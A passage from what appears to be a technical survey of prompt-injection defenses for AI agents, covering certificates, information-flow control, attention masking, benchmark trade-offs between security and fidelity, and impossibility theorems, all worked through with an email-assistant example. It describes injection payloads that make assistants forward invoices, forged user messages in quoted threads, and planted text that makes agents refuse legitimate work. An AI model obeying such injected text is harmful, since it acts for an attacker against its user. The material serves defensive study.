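### Why the email assistant gains nothing

The mail assistant has one document to summarize, so $k=1$. If that email contains a payload, $k'=1$ as well, and there are no honest documents to outvote it. The certificate treats the whole email as the attacker's, even though the sender wrote 400 of its 460 tokens honestly.

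Splitting the email into pieces does not solve this. Ten pieces of 46 tokens would put the 60-token payload in two or three of them, which leaves a majority free of the attacker's words only if the attacker did not write the whole email. Even then, the date of a meeting probably appears in only one piece, so a vote would drop it along with the payload, and the summary would keep only what the sender repeated. Inserting the payload also moves the later text into different pieces, so even the pieces without any of the attacker's words may differ from those of the clean email.

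The method could help if the user instead asks when the company retreat starts and five colleagues have mentioned the date in separate emails, because one malicious email cannot change the result of a vote. For a summary of a single email, a guarantee that holds against any text of any length would require that the protected output not depend on that email at all.

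## Guarantees that hold for any document and the usefulness they cost

The strongest guarantee for a single email is whole-document invariance, which means that an output or action stays the same whatever the untrusted document says. It sets no budget for the attacker's changes, so it holds however long or well worded the payload is. Computer security has long had a version of this idea. In *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld describe one form of integrity in which trusted output does not depend on untrusted input. If everything the mail assistant produced had this property, no injection would work, but the assistant would also be unable to use the email.

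### An output that never changes

Let $q$ be the user's request, $X$ the document and $Y$ the output, which may be partly random. Invariance means that each possible output $y$ has the same probability, $c(y)$, for every document $x$. Whatever mix of emails the user receives, the overall probability of $y$ is then

$$P(Y=y\mid q)=\sum_x P(x\mid q)\,P(Y=y\mid q,x)=c(y)\sum_x P(x\mid q)=c(y).$$

Knowing the document therefore does not change the odds of any output. The two are independent, so their mutual information $I(X;Y\mid q)$, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is zero.

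Suppose the email moves a meeting to one of 20 equally likely dates. An invariant summary that names one date is right at most one time in 20, which is no better than guessing.

In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider call this mutual information between untrusted input and trusted output "contamination". Their measure counts harmless information too. A program that outputs a trusted value next to an exact copy of an untrusted one is contaminated, even though a reader could ignore the copy. By this measure, every useful fact in a summary of an untrusted email is contamination.

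The proof also implies a limit on certificates with small budgets. Anyone can turn one email into any other by inserting, deleting or replacing one token at a time. If a summarizer had a certified radius of at least one edit at every email, its summary would stay the same at each step, so every email would get the same summary. A useful summarizer must therefore change its summary of some emails after a one-token edit, such as a change to the date of a meeting.

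### Fixing the action but not the text

A weaker guarantee is that the email cannot affect which actions the assistant takes, although it can affect what the assistant writes. When the user asks for a summary, the system decides from the request alone to fetch the email, show a summary and send nothing. Software around the model then ignores any other tool call. The user still gets a real summary, and the assistant never forwards the invoices, whatever the 60-token payload contains.

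The attacker can still corrupt that summary. Costa, Köpf and colleagues note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that an email could contain an instruction to write an empty one. A payload could also make the model write that a meeting was canceled or advise the user to forward the invoices personally.

The guarantee rules out tasks in which the right action depends on what the document says. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data are, and data-dependent otherwise. In AgentDojo, they classified 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks as data-dependent, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the simulated Slack workspace tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Even a better model cannot complete these under the guarantee,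 because the guarantee forbids following the file's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning on the policy checks in CaMeL, a defense that keeps untrusted text out of action planning, halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

The security result does not measure these losses in usefulness. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor denying every tool call trivially meets his security criterion, so designers have to check separately that the agent completes its task.

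### Fixing the recipient but not the message

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize the email and send the summary to Dana in accounting. The request determines the action and the recipient, but the message must depend on the email. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that allows this by requiring the decision to send and the recipient to come from trusted text, while letting the message contain untrusted text.

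The payload can no longer send anything to an outside address, but it can still influence the message Dana reads under the user's name. It might add a request that she forward the invoices herself, which she is more likely to do for a colleague than for a stranger. If Dana also uses an assistant, the message may carry the payload into that assistant's input.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) is a defense with this kind of guarantee for agents that run on small language models. It lets the agent send a message or make a payment only if the recipient or amount appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. Across 15 models, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the undefended agents. The count leaves out attacks that only try to add a sentence to the agent's final answer, because CapLite does not defend against them. CapLite also does not restrict the text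 of messages.

With no attack, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for the undefended agents. The guarantee probably accounts for only part of this gap. In 43% of the failures, the small model's plan omitted an action the task needed. In another 38%, the agent carried out its whole plan, or answered a question that required no action, and still failed. Only 8–12% of the failures occurred because a necessary value, such as a recipient, appeared only in a document, so CapLite asked the user to confirm it, which the test counted as a failure. But CapLite must also commit to its plan before reading anything, which may have caused some of the planning failures.

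Fixing the recipient does not prevent a leak when the recipient is the attacker. If the user asks the assistant to reply to the attacker's email, the attacker receives whatever the payload causes the assistant to include. The user then needs a guarantee of confidentiality as well as integrity. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality rules, which keep sensitive data from unauthorized destinations, from integrity rules, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input.

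Absolute confidentiality, which requires that nothing the attacker receives depend on the user's data, is also too strict. It would forbid Dongol's example of an assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when the user is free. Dongol instead compares the assistant with a version that never obeys untrusted text, and counts as a leak only what the injection reveals beyond what that version would. Sending the calendar is acceptable because a genuine meeting request would have obtained it, but sending a password reset code is a leak.

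### Letting a few bits through

Many tasks need only a small fact from the document. One model can read the email and return an answer $m(x)$ of $b$ bits, and a separate component can then choose the action from the request and that answer:

$$A=g(q,m(x)).$$

There are at most $2^b$ possible answers, so for a given request the possible emails can lead to at most $2^b$ different actions. If $g$ is partly random, they can lead to at most $2^b$ different probability distributions over actions. The contamination is at most $b$ bits, since $I(X;A\mid q)\le H(m(X))\le b$, where $H(m(X))$ is the entropy of the answer. These limits are the same for a 60,000-token payload as for a 60-token one.

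If the user says "if this email asks for the March invoices, forward them to Dana," one bit is enough for the task, and the attacker can only control whether Dana gets the invoices, not send them anywhere else. But one bit can still allow harm. If the user says "if the sender is our new accountant, send them the tax file," the attacker only needs a "yes" to get the file. Security therefore depends on the worst of the $2^b$ outcomes, and a designer can check all of them in advance when $b$ is small. Three bits give eight outcomes, while 30 bits give more than a billion.

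An assistant that asks $k$ questions with $b$-bit answers receives up to $kb$ bits in total, which allows up to $2^{kb}$ outcomes. Clarkson and Schneider show that adding up the bits can overstate the contamination, because answers may overlap. In their example, one run reveals the last bit of an untrusted number and another reveals the last two, so the total is two bits rather than three.

The limit also covers only the decision that depends on the short answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user wants a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. A single yes-or-no answer determines whether the assistant creates the event. A second query then extracts the date, time and participants, which go straight to the calendar. The attacker has one bit of influence over whether the assistant creates an event, but much more over its contents.

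In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the model that read untrusted text send only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the model that chose actions. They measured how much less useful the system became under this limit.

| Agent (model) | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted |
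|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The loss of usefulness seems to depend on how much information the task needs. Identifying a one-hour slot in a working week takes about six bits. The shopping agent reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, which together take less than seven bits. Bug reports explain problems in words, so reducing them to categories, files and line numbers leaves out much of the explanation.

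The zeros in the last column apply to payloads written as commands. A malicious reviewer could still persuade the reading model to give a good product a low score. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent such deception, which they consider distinct from prompt injection. The shopping agent uses the median of the scores, so one false review usually has little effect.

Restricting the type of data does not by itself limit the number of bits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17.6 bits, so 17 64-bit integers could encode any 60-token payload. The receiving model would have to decode the integers and then obey the resulting text, which seems unlikely, but counting bits does not rule it out. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this.

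### Masking attention by trust level

Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), described in *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025), tries to separate trusted from untrusted text inside a single model. It assigns every token a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user, tools, documents and web pages. A cryptographic signature prevents an attacker from changing these labels. CIV then sets certain connections to exactly zero in attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information between positions in the text.

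Gupta's theorem concerns a token $p$ that has lower trust than a token $q$. After all $N$ layers of the model, the internal state $H_q$ at the trusted position does not depend on the input $e_p$ at the untrusted one:

$$\frac{\partial H_q^{(N)}}{\partial e_p}=0.$$

The proof proceeds layer by layer. The positions start out separate, and only attention mixes them. If no position can attend to a less trusted one, information from a less trusted position $p$ can't reach a more trusted position $q$ even indirectly, because any route from $p$ to $q$ would include a step from a lower trust level to a higher one.

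However, the mask printed in the paper stops less trusted positions from reading more trusted ones and allows the reverse. This is a confidentiality rule, but the theorem requires an integrity rule, which would stop more trusted positions from reading less trusted ones. The mismatch is probably more than a misprint, since the mask appears twice and another part of the design assumes the same restriction.

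Even with the mask reversed, the theorem would add little for the mail assistant. It would protect the positions that hold the operator's instructions and the user's request, but in the models Gupta modified, Llama 3 and Mistral, each position can attend only to earlier ones. An email placed after the request therefore cannot affect the request's internal state, even without CIV.

The theorem does not protect the reply, because generated tokens in CIV inherit the lowest trust level in their history. Everything the assistant writes after reading the email therefore has the email's trust level. The theorem does not limit how untrusted text affects other text at the same level, so the reply could contain the order to forward the invoices. If the reply had the user's trust level, it would have to be independent of the email, and the assistant could not summarize the email. The trust label could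 still be useful if other software refused to carry out low-trust tool calls.

Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded against CIV, compared with about half against the unprotected model. The theorem does not explain this result. The proof requires the mask in every layer, but Gupta describes replacing 20 of the 32 decoder layers in Llama-3-8B.

On benign tasks, 93.1% of CIV's output tokens matched those of the unprotected model. The ten kinds of task included mathematics, translation and writing code, for which the user can supply all the necessary text, so the result is weak evidence that a model protected by CIV can still work with an untrusted email. Response time roughly doubled, from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

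### Bounding each answer for every prompt

A guarantee can cover every prompt without making the output constant if it only limits how likely certain outputs are. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, ICLR 2025) uses this approach to keep a chatbot on topic. In its example, a user tries to get a health-advice chatbot to help with tax fraud.

Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model $L$ writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. A small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted domain, calculates how likely that answer is without seeing the prompt. VALID accepts an answer of $N$ tokens if

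$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN,$$

where $k$ sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then VALID declines to answer.

The bound follows directly from this test. On any one try, the system outputs $y$ with probability $L(y\mid x)$ if $y$ passes and with probability zero if it fails. Passing means that $L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$, so the probability cannot exceed $2^{kN}G(y)$ in either case. Adding up $T$ tries gives

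$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where $M$ is the complete system. The prompt does not appear on the right, so the bound holds for every prompt of any length. If the guide model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.01, then with $k=2$ and $T=1$ the system outputs that answer with a probability of at most about $10^{-14}$.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions with Llama-3-8B as the main model. Without restrictions, the model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. The score fell to 66.7% when they required a bound of $10^{-5}$ on the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set, and to 47.7% with a bound of $10^{-10}$. Each bound covers only one answer, but many different wordings may serve an attacker's purpose. A million wordings with a bound of $10^{-10}$ each could have a combined probability of up to $10^{-4}$. Emde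 and colleagues note that calculating the total for all forbidden answers is intractable.

For the mail assistant, forwarding an email is on topic. The bound depends only on the output, so it is the same whether the user or the payload asked for the forward. Suppose that when a user asks the assistant to forward the March invoices to a particular address, it does so with probability 0.9. The bound for that output must then be at least 0.9, so an injected order for the same forward could succeed just as often without exceeding the bound.

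The guide model might give an unfamiliar address a very low probability, and VALID could then block the forward to the attacker. But it would also block the user's first message to a new contact, much as a simple list of approved addresses would. Emde and colleagues describe the same weakness in a tax chatbot. VALID may accept "Once a year" as a reply to "How often should I shower?" because it is a normal answer to a question about tax reports.

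### Security gained by dropping text

Defenses without proofs can also become more secure by discarding part of the document. Ordinary tests do not detect this because they count only successful attacks, but the SecFid benchmark was designed to measure it. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a model can treat an injected instruction: execute it, process it as data, or ignore it.

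In one example, the user asks for all the universities mentioned in a text, and the text contains the injected sentence "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that executes the injection answers "California". A model that processes it as data adds Stanford to the list, as the user's request requires. A model that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 such cases in counting, extraction, translation and editing tasks.

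The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SecAlign is the Meta-SecAlign training method. ISE and ASIDE modify the model to separate instructions from data, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt. The rates can add up to more than 100% because a model can both translate an injected question and answer it.

| Defense | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
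| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens ignored the injected text more often. Among the cases where the undefended model had obeyed the injection, SecAlign processed the text correctly in 54.0% and ignored it in 36.6%, compared with 26.8% and 60.3% for DefensiveTokens.

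Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model does not execute the injection, and fidelity as the share in which the model does not ignore the injection. None of the 48 combinations of model, defense and reasoning setting scored high on both. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. Adding SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% and lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity.

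This definition of fidelity inflates the scores of models that obey injections, because it doesn't count a model as having "ignored" the text if it answers the injected question and neglects the user's task. Llama 3.3 70B processed the text correctly in only 57.1% of cases without a defense and in 70.1% with SecAlign, so by that measure SecAlign made the model more useful on attacked documents.

Much of the loss also seems avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8B SecAlign model further to prefer processing injections over ignoring them, and ignoring them over executing them. On editing tasks, which they left out of the training, the share of ignored injections fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share executed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. Setting reasoning to high also raised average security by 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by only 0.9. Unlike with whole-document invariance, no proof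 shows that these defenses had to discard what they did.

In a further test with 252 tool-using scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never made the attacker's tool call, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. SecAlign 70B had a fidelity of 31.7%, compared with 44.0% for the undefended model, so the defense explains only part of its low score.

The security figures apply to fixed injections that Hermon and colleagues did not adapt to each defense, so SecAlign's 99.3% does not contradict its failure against adaptive attacks.

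How much text a defense should drop depends on the costs of each kind of error. Suppose a passage has probability $\alpha$ of being unsafe, following an attack costs $C_{\mathrm{sec}}$, and dropping legitimate text costs $C_{\mathrm{fid}}$. If the only choices are to process the passage or drop it, dropping is better when

$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\mathrm{fid}}}{C_{\mathrm{fid}}+C_{\mathrm{sec}}}.$$

If leaking the invoices would be 99 times as bad as omitting a sentence from the summary, the assistant should drop any passage with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. Ordinary requests such as "please send me the signed lease" could easily exceed that threshold.

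## Impossibility theorems for prompt injection defenses

A defense that drops doubtful text loses some legitimate content to improve security. Three arguments from 2026 are meant to prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable, because no defense of a certain design can stop every attack without disrupting legitimate use. They limit what the defenses can achieve, whereas the black-box tightness of a smoothing bound limits only what a defender can prove from a clean score.

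### Continuous wrappers and the edge of the safe set

*The Defense Trilemma*, which appeared in April 2026 with computer-checked proofs, concerns wrappers. A wrapper $D$ rewrites each prompt $x$ into a prompt $D(x)$ before the model reads it. A function $f$ scores how harmful the model's response to a prompt is, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. The theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar scores, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. (It also needs a mild technical condition, that the space is Hausdorff.) Some prompts must be safe and some must score above $\tau$. No wrapper can then meet all three of these requirements:

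- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, which here means that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so every rewritten prompt is safe.

The proof uses a point on the edge of the safe set. Because $f$ is continuous, any prompt close enough to a safe prompt is also safe, so the safe set does not include its own edge. Because the space is connected and also contains unsafe prompts, that edge has at least one point $z$. The score of $z$ is at most $\tau$ because safe prompts come arbitrarily close to it, and since $z$ is not itself safe, its score is exactly $\tau$. The wrapper is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so it must also leave $z$ unchanged. The model therefore receives a prompt whose score is not below the threshold, which means the wrapper is incomplete.

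In a one-dimensional example, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own harm score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so if it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged.

The failure can be very small. For example, a wrapper that sends every $x$ above 0.5 to $1-x$ and leaves every other $x$ unchanged is continuous, and it lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.1. It fails only at 0.5, and that failure does no harm if the model's response there is a refusal.

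Two further results limit how well a wrapper can do near $z$. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the wrapper stretches distances by a factor of at most $K$, then

$$|f(D(x))-\tau|\ \le\ LK\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,z).$$

With $L=K=1$ in the example, a prompt at 0.51 cannot end up below 0.49. The strongest result identifies prompts that stay unsafe, namely those with

$$f(x)>\tau+\ell(K+1)\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,z),$$

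where $\ell$ limits how fast the score changes along the wrapper's own moves. The wrapper cannot move $x$ farther than $(K+1)\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,z)$, so the last term is the largest reduction it can make. The result therefore covers prompts that are too harmful for this particular wrapper to fix. There may be no such prompts, and there are none in the example.

The researchers tested the theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They mapped 82 groups of prompts as points, based on how indirectly a prompt asks for something unsafe and how strongly it invokes authority. They then simulated wrappers that moved points on the map, without rewriting any real prompts. One smooth wrapper left 68 points unsafe, of which the theorem had predicted three. Among wrappers that could jump, a longer reach left fewer points unsafe, from 55 at one grid step to none at eight. GPT-5 Mini never scored above the threshold of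 0.5, so the theorem did not apply to it.

### Discrete text and refusals

The theorem does not apply to text because it requires a connected space, and text is discrete, with no intermediate points between one token and the next. Every rewriting rule on a discrete space is continuous, so a wrapper that removed the payload from the 460-token email and left every safe email unchanged would meet all three requirements.

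The trilemma paper offers two answers to this objection. The first is a proof that any finite set of observed scores, some safe and some unsafe, extends to a continuous function on a connected space. The proof is correct, but the guaranteed failure may then lie at one of the added points, which no attacker can type. The second answer is that the vectors a model uses internally form a continuous space. This is also true, but someone who writes an email can reach only the vectors of real tokens.

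Their other answer is a direct proof for finite sets. Suppose a wrapper leaves safe prompts alone and makes every output safe, and take any unsafe prompt $u$. Its rewrite $D(u)$ is safe, so the wrapper leaves that rewrite unchanged:

$$D(D(u))=D(u).$$

The prompts $u$ and $D(u)$ are different, but $D$ maps both to the same output. A complete wrapper must therefore give some unsafe prompts the same output as safe ones.

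For the mail assistant, merging the attacked email with the clean one is what a filter should do, and the developers agree that this is how a defense works, not a defect. But after merging, the assistant can no longer tell the user about the attack, so any logging has to happen before the wrapper runs. Merging can also remove text the user needs, for instance when the user asks for a translation of the whole email. Hermon and colleagues measured this kind of loss.

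The continuous theorem also doesn't apply to a defense that may refuse, because such a defense jumps from passing a prompt to blocking it. *The Defense Trilemma* lists this "hard rejecter" as the option left to a designer who gives up continuity but keeps the other two requirements. A designer who gives up utility instead can use a wrapper that replaces every prompt with the same safe one, but this is as useless as a summary that stays the same whatever the document says.

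Many deployed detectors already either block a prompt or pass it. To do this perfectly, a detector would have to know exactly which prompts are unsafe, and the theorem assumes this knowledge by treating $f$ as given. Real detectors fail because they estimate $f$ badly, so the trilemma does not explain why adaptive attacks beat the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

Attackers can also exploit refusal. The utility requirement protects only safe prompts, so blocking the attacked email counts as a complete success even though the user loses the sender's 400 tokens. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies attackers who seek this outcome by planting text that makes an agent refuse legitimate work.

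The trilemma's stated scope is narrow and excludes safety training, changes to the model's architecture, discontinuous filters, combinations of defenses, and human review.

### Instructions and data in one embedding space

The inseparability theorem of June 2026 concerns an obstacle inside the model. A language model uses the same table to turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, wherever the token came from, so the word "forward" has the same embedding in the user's request as in an attacker's email. The theorem applies to models that work this way and have no enforced separation between instructions and data.

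It defines perfect prevention through a property called semantic-faithful control. The model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory, must depend only on the meaning of the untrusted text and not on its wording. If $s$ is the trusted text and $C$ stands for the control decisions, the property requires

$$C(s,u)=C(s,u')\quad\text{whenever } u \text{ and } u' \text{ have the same meaning.}$$

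The argument has three premises:

- Untrusted text enters the computation behind control decisions, because the positions where the model writes its output attend to the document.
- The model can work out where text came from only by using the shared vectors, and it sometimes errs.
- Each meaning has a vast number of wordings, and the model learns to treat them alike only from a finite set of training examples.

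The second premise includes a formula for the lowest possible error rate when classifying text by origin. With equal amounts of trusted and untrusted text, that rate is $\tfrac12(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ measures how far apart the two distributions of vectors are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At $\delta=0.9$, the error rate is 5%.

No filter inside the model can identify the source perfectly, so a defense there has to rely on learned behavior. Training examples do not cover every wording, and correct behavior on the examples does not imply correct behavior on the rest. Therefore, no mechanism that works only within the shared representations can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input.

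The developers compare this with computers that keep code and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies data that overwrites part of a program's memory, and the machine may then run that data as code. Containing such attacks took about three decades of partial fixes, including memory that the processor refuses to execute and languages such as Rust that prevent the error. The developers expect injection to need a similar combination, with separate channels for instructions and data serving the purpose of non-executable memory. The comparison is not part of the proof, and it is imperfect because a program seldom needs to run its input as code, while an assistant often has to act on requests in an email.

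The definition is the weakest part of the argument. An assistant satisfies semantic-faithful control if it forwards the invoices whenever an email asks for them, however the request is worded. An assistant that never forwards anything still violates the property if it explicitly refuses some wordings and silently ignores others. So failing to guarantee the property does not mean an attack will succeed. In the accompanying test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did not comply with any of five injection techniques, although the injected text changed the length and phrasing of their replies.

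The step from training examples to new wordings also does not prove impossibility. Good results on a finite sample do not guarantee good results on other texts, which is why researchers want certificates, but a proof can rely on something other than training examples. For example, SAFER's synonym certificates and CERT-ED's deletion certificates rely on how the random noise works, so they also cover texts outside the training data. The third premise excludes such methods by assuming that only training makes the model treat different wordings alike.

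The evidence that the vectors overlap is also thin. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages, depending on the tokenizer. That shows a shared vocabulary, but a model can also use position and context to tell the two apart. A statistical distance between the model's internal states for the two groups stayed below its maximum at every layer tested, but two tight clusters can be close by this measure and still be perfectly separable.

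The theorem exempts models that tag each token with its source in a way that users cannot alter. The paper cites ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings, as an early example. Exempt models are not necessarily secure, and ASIDE did not stop every injection in the SecFid benchmark.

### One email, two situations

Separating instructions from data cannot settle every case, because whether an assistant should act may depend on whether a claim in a document is true. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The added sentence is a claim, not an instruction, and the right response depends on whether it is true.

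Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyze such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. A norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition that permits the flow, such as consent. They apply the same five parts to an agent's actions.

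An attacker can supply a false value for any of the five that, if true, would make the action appropriate. A defender who rejects all such claims will also reject true ones. The attacker can also leave the five unchanged and appeal to the user's interests, for instance by writing that an important client is about to leave. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate actions.

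A revision of November 2026 adds a formal version. Take two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information after making every check available to it. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has produced the same appearance and the action is wrong. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it acts with the same probability $p$ in both. It carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate action with probability $1-p$, so

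$$P(\text{act}\mid\text{attack})+P(\text{block}\mid\text{legitimate})=p+(1-p)=1.$$

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. An agent that pays 70% of refund claims like this one pays 70% of the false ones and refuses 30% of the true ones.

This does not mean that half of all decisions are wrong. If one claim in 100 is false, an agent that pays every claim errs 1% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm paying a false claim does compared with refusing a valid one.

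The proof is short and correct, so the argument depends on whether such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not prove that they exist in every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove a pair by making the two situations look different. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents act with less supervision, but the theorem does not imply this.

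Their experiments don't settle the matter either. They built 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in one clause, which either falsely claims that the assistant already has authorization or neutrally invites a reply. Two versions of the detector Prompt Guard barely distinguished them, ranking an email with a false claim above a neutral one 43% and 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the user had asked only for a summary or a similar reading task, Llama 3.3 70B still sent an email in response to 54.0% of the emails with false claims and 49.8% of the neutral ones. With SecAlign, the rates rose to 88.2% and 85.1%.

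In this test, however, the right action depends only on the user's request. The assistant should never send anything when the user asks it to read, and should reply when the user authorizes replies. Ordinary software that followed this rule would be right every time. The results show that current models judge authorization badly, but they don't show that good judgment is impossible.

In a stronger attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used feedback on the assistant's responses to rewrite the email for up to 15 rounds, in three separate attempts. The attack made an assistant built on the same model send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. It most often forged an earlier message from the user inside the quoted thread. A system that can search the user's sent mail could detect this forgery, so the theorem does not rule out a defense against it. The refund claim is harder to check if the department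 head approved it in an unrecorded conversation.

The same difficulty appears when an AI gives advice that anyone can read. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one broad class of games, such advice cannot always give a defender the best strategy without also giving an attacker enough information to find his own best strategy. The result assumes the AI cannot tell the defender from the attacker. The paper also constructs a game in which revealing only part of the information helps the defender and not the attacker, so the conflict does not arise in every case.

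### Detectors and payloads of any length

An ideal certificate would guarantee that a detector flags every document containing an injection, however long the document is, and passes every other document. Unlimited document length is not an obstacle to such a guarantee in principle.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study the corresponding question for guards that check a model's output. If the model can produce every finite string, a perfect guard, meaning one that makes no mistakes, exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. For any other policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings, though this sets no minimum for its average error. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect guard exists.

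The same reasoning applies to documents, because every model has a maximum input length. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a limit of one million tokens, there are about $10^{5{,}300{,}000}$ possible documents. If each document has one correct label, then a complete list of correct labels exists, but nobody could compile it.

The trilemma does not rule out a certified detector, because a yes-or-no answer is not a continuous rewrite. But the token-by-token argument that limits certified summarizers is a discrete counterpart of the trilemma's boundary argument, and it also applies to detectors. As tokens are added one at a time to turn a clean email into an attacked one, a single token changes the correct label from "clean" to "injected", so no accurate detector can have a positive radius at every document.

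Useful partial certificates are still possible. CERT-ED's spam guarantee requires a positive radius only for the messages it covers. The guarantee from window testing has no radius, so it holds for surrounding text of any length.

Window testing still depends on the detector recognizing the payload. The inseparability theorem is relevant despite its flaws, because a high detection rate on sample payloads does not prove that the detector will catch other wordings. Certifying the detector for all wordings would require a structural reason that it treats them alike. SAFER provides such a reason for words in a fixed synonym table, but the table covers only a small fraction of the ways to ask for an invoice.

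Even a detector that understood every wording would face the problem of identical emails. "Please forward the March invoices to Dana" may be a routine request from a colleague or an order from someone who has taken over that colleague's account. A detector that reads only the document must give both emails the same label. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the test documents consists of such pairs, with one legitimate email and one attack in each. The detector is right about at most half of them, so its certified accuracy satisfies

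$$\mathrm{CA}(r)\le 1-\frac{\rho}{2}\quad\text{for every budget } r\ge 0.$$

If 10% of the documents are in such pairs, the limit is 95%, even at budget zero. More information, such as the user's request, a record of past approvals or a phone call to the colleague, can raise this limit, but a better proof or a larger model cannot.

This limit on labels does not apply to guarantees about actions. An assistant can refuse to forward anything when the only authorization is in an email, which sets $p=0$ for every pair and holds for documents of any length. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that can see and stop every action can enforce such a rule exactly. Dongol proves a related result for leaks when software revokes the tools an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, but the proof covers only a stated class of model behavior. With $p=0$, the second error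 rate in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem is 100%, so the assistant also refuses every genuine request whose only authorization is in the email.

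## System-level guarantees and the research value of model-level certificates

To send email, a language model writes a request for a tool call, which an ordinary program carries out or refuses. A rule in that program, such as one that blocks outgoing mail during a summary, therefore holds whatever the model writes. The proof of this system-level guarantee concerns the program's code, so it needs no noisy copies or token budget.

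Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes three conditions for one from a 1972 report by J. P. Anderson: every action must pass through the monitor, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. The paper compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of a query before inserting the user's text. English has no grammar that separates commands from data, so a defender has to separate them outside the model.

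### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The system uses two language models, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

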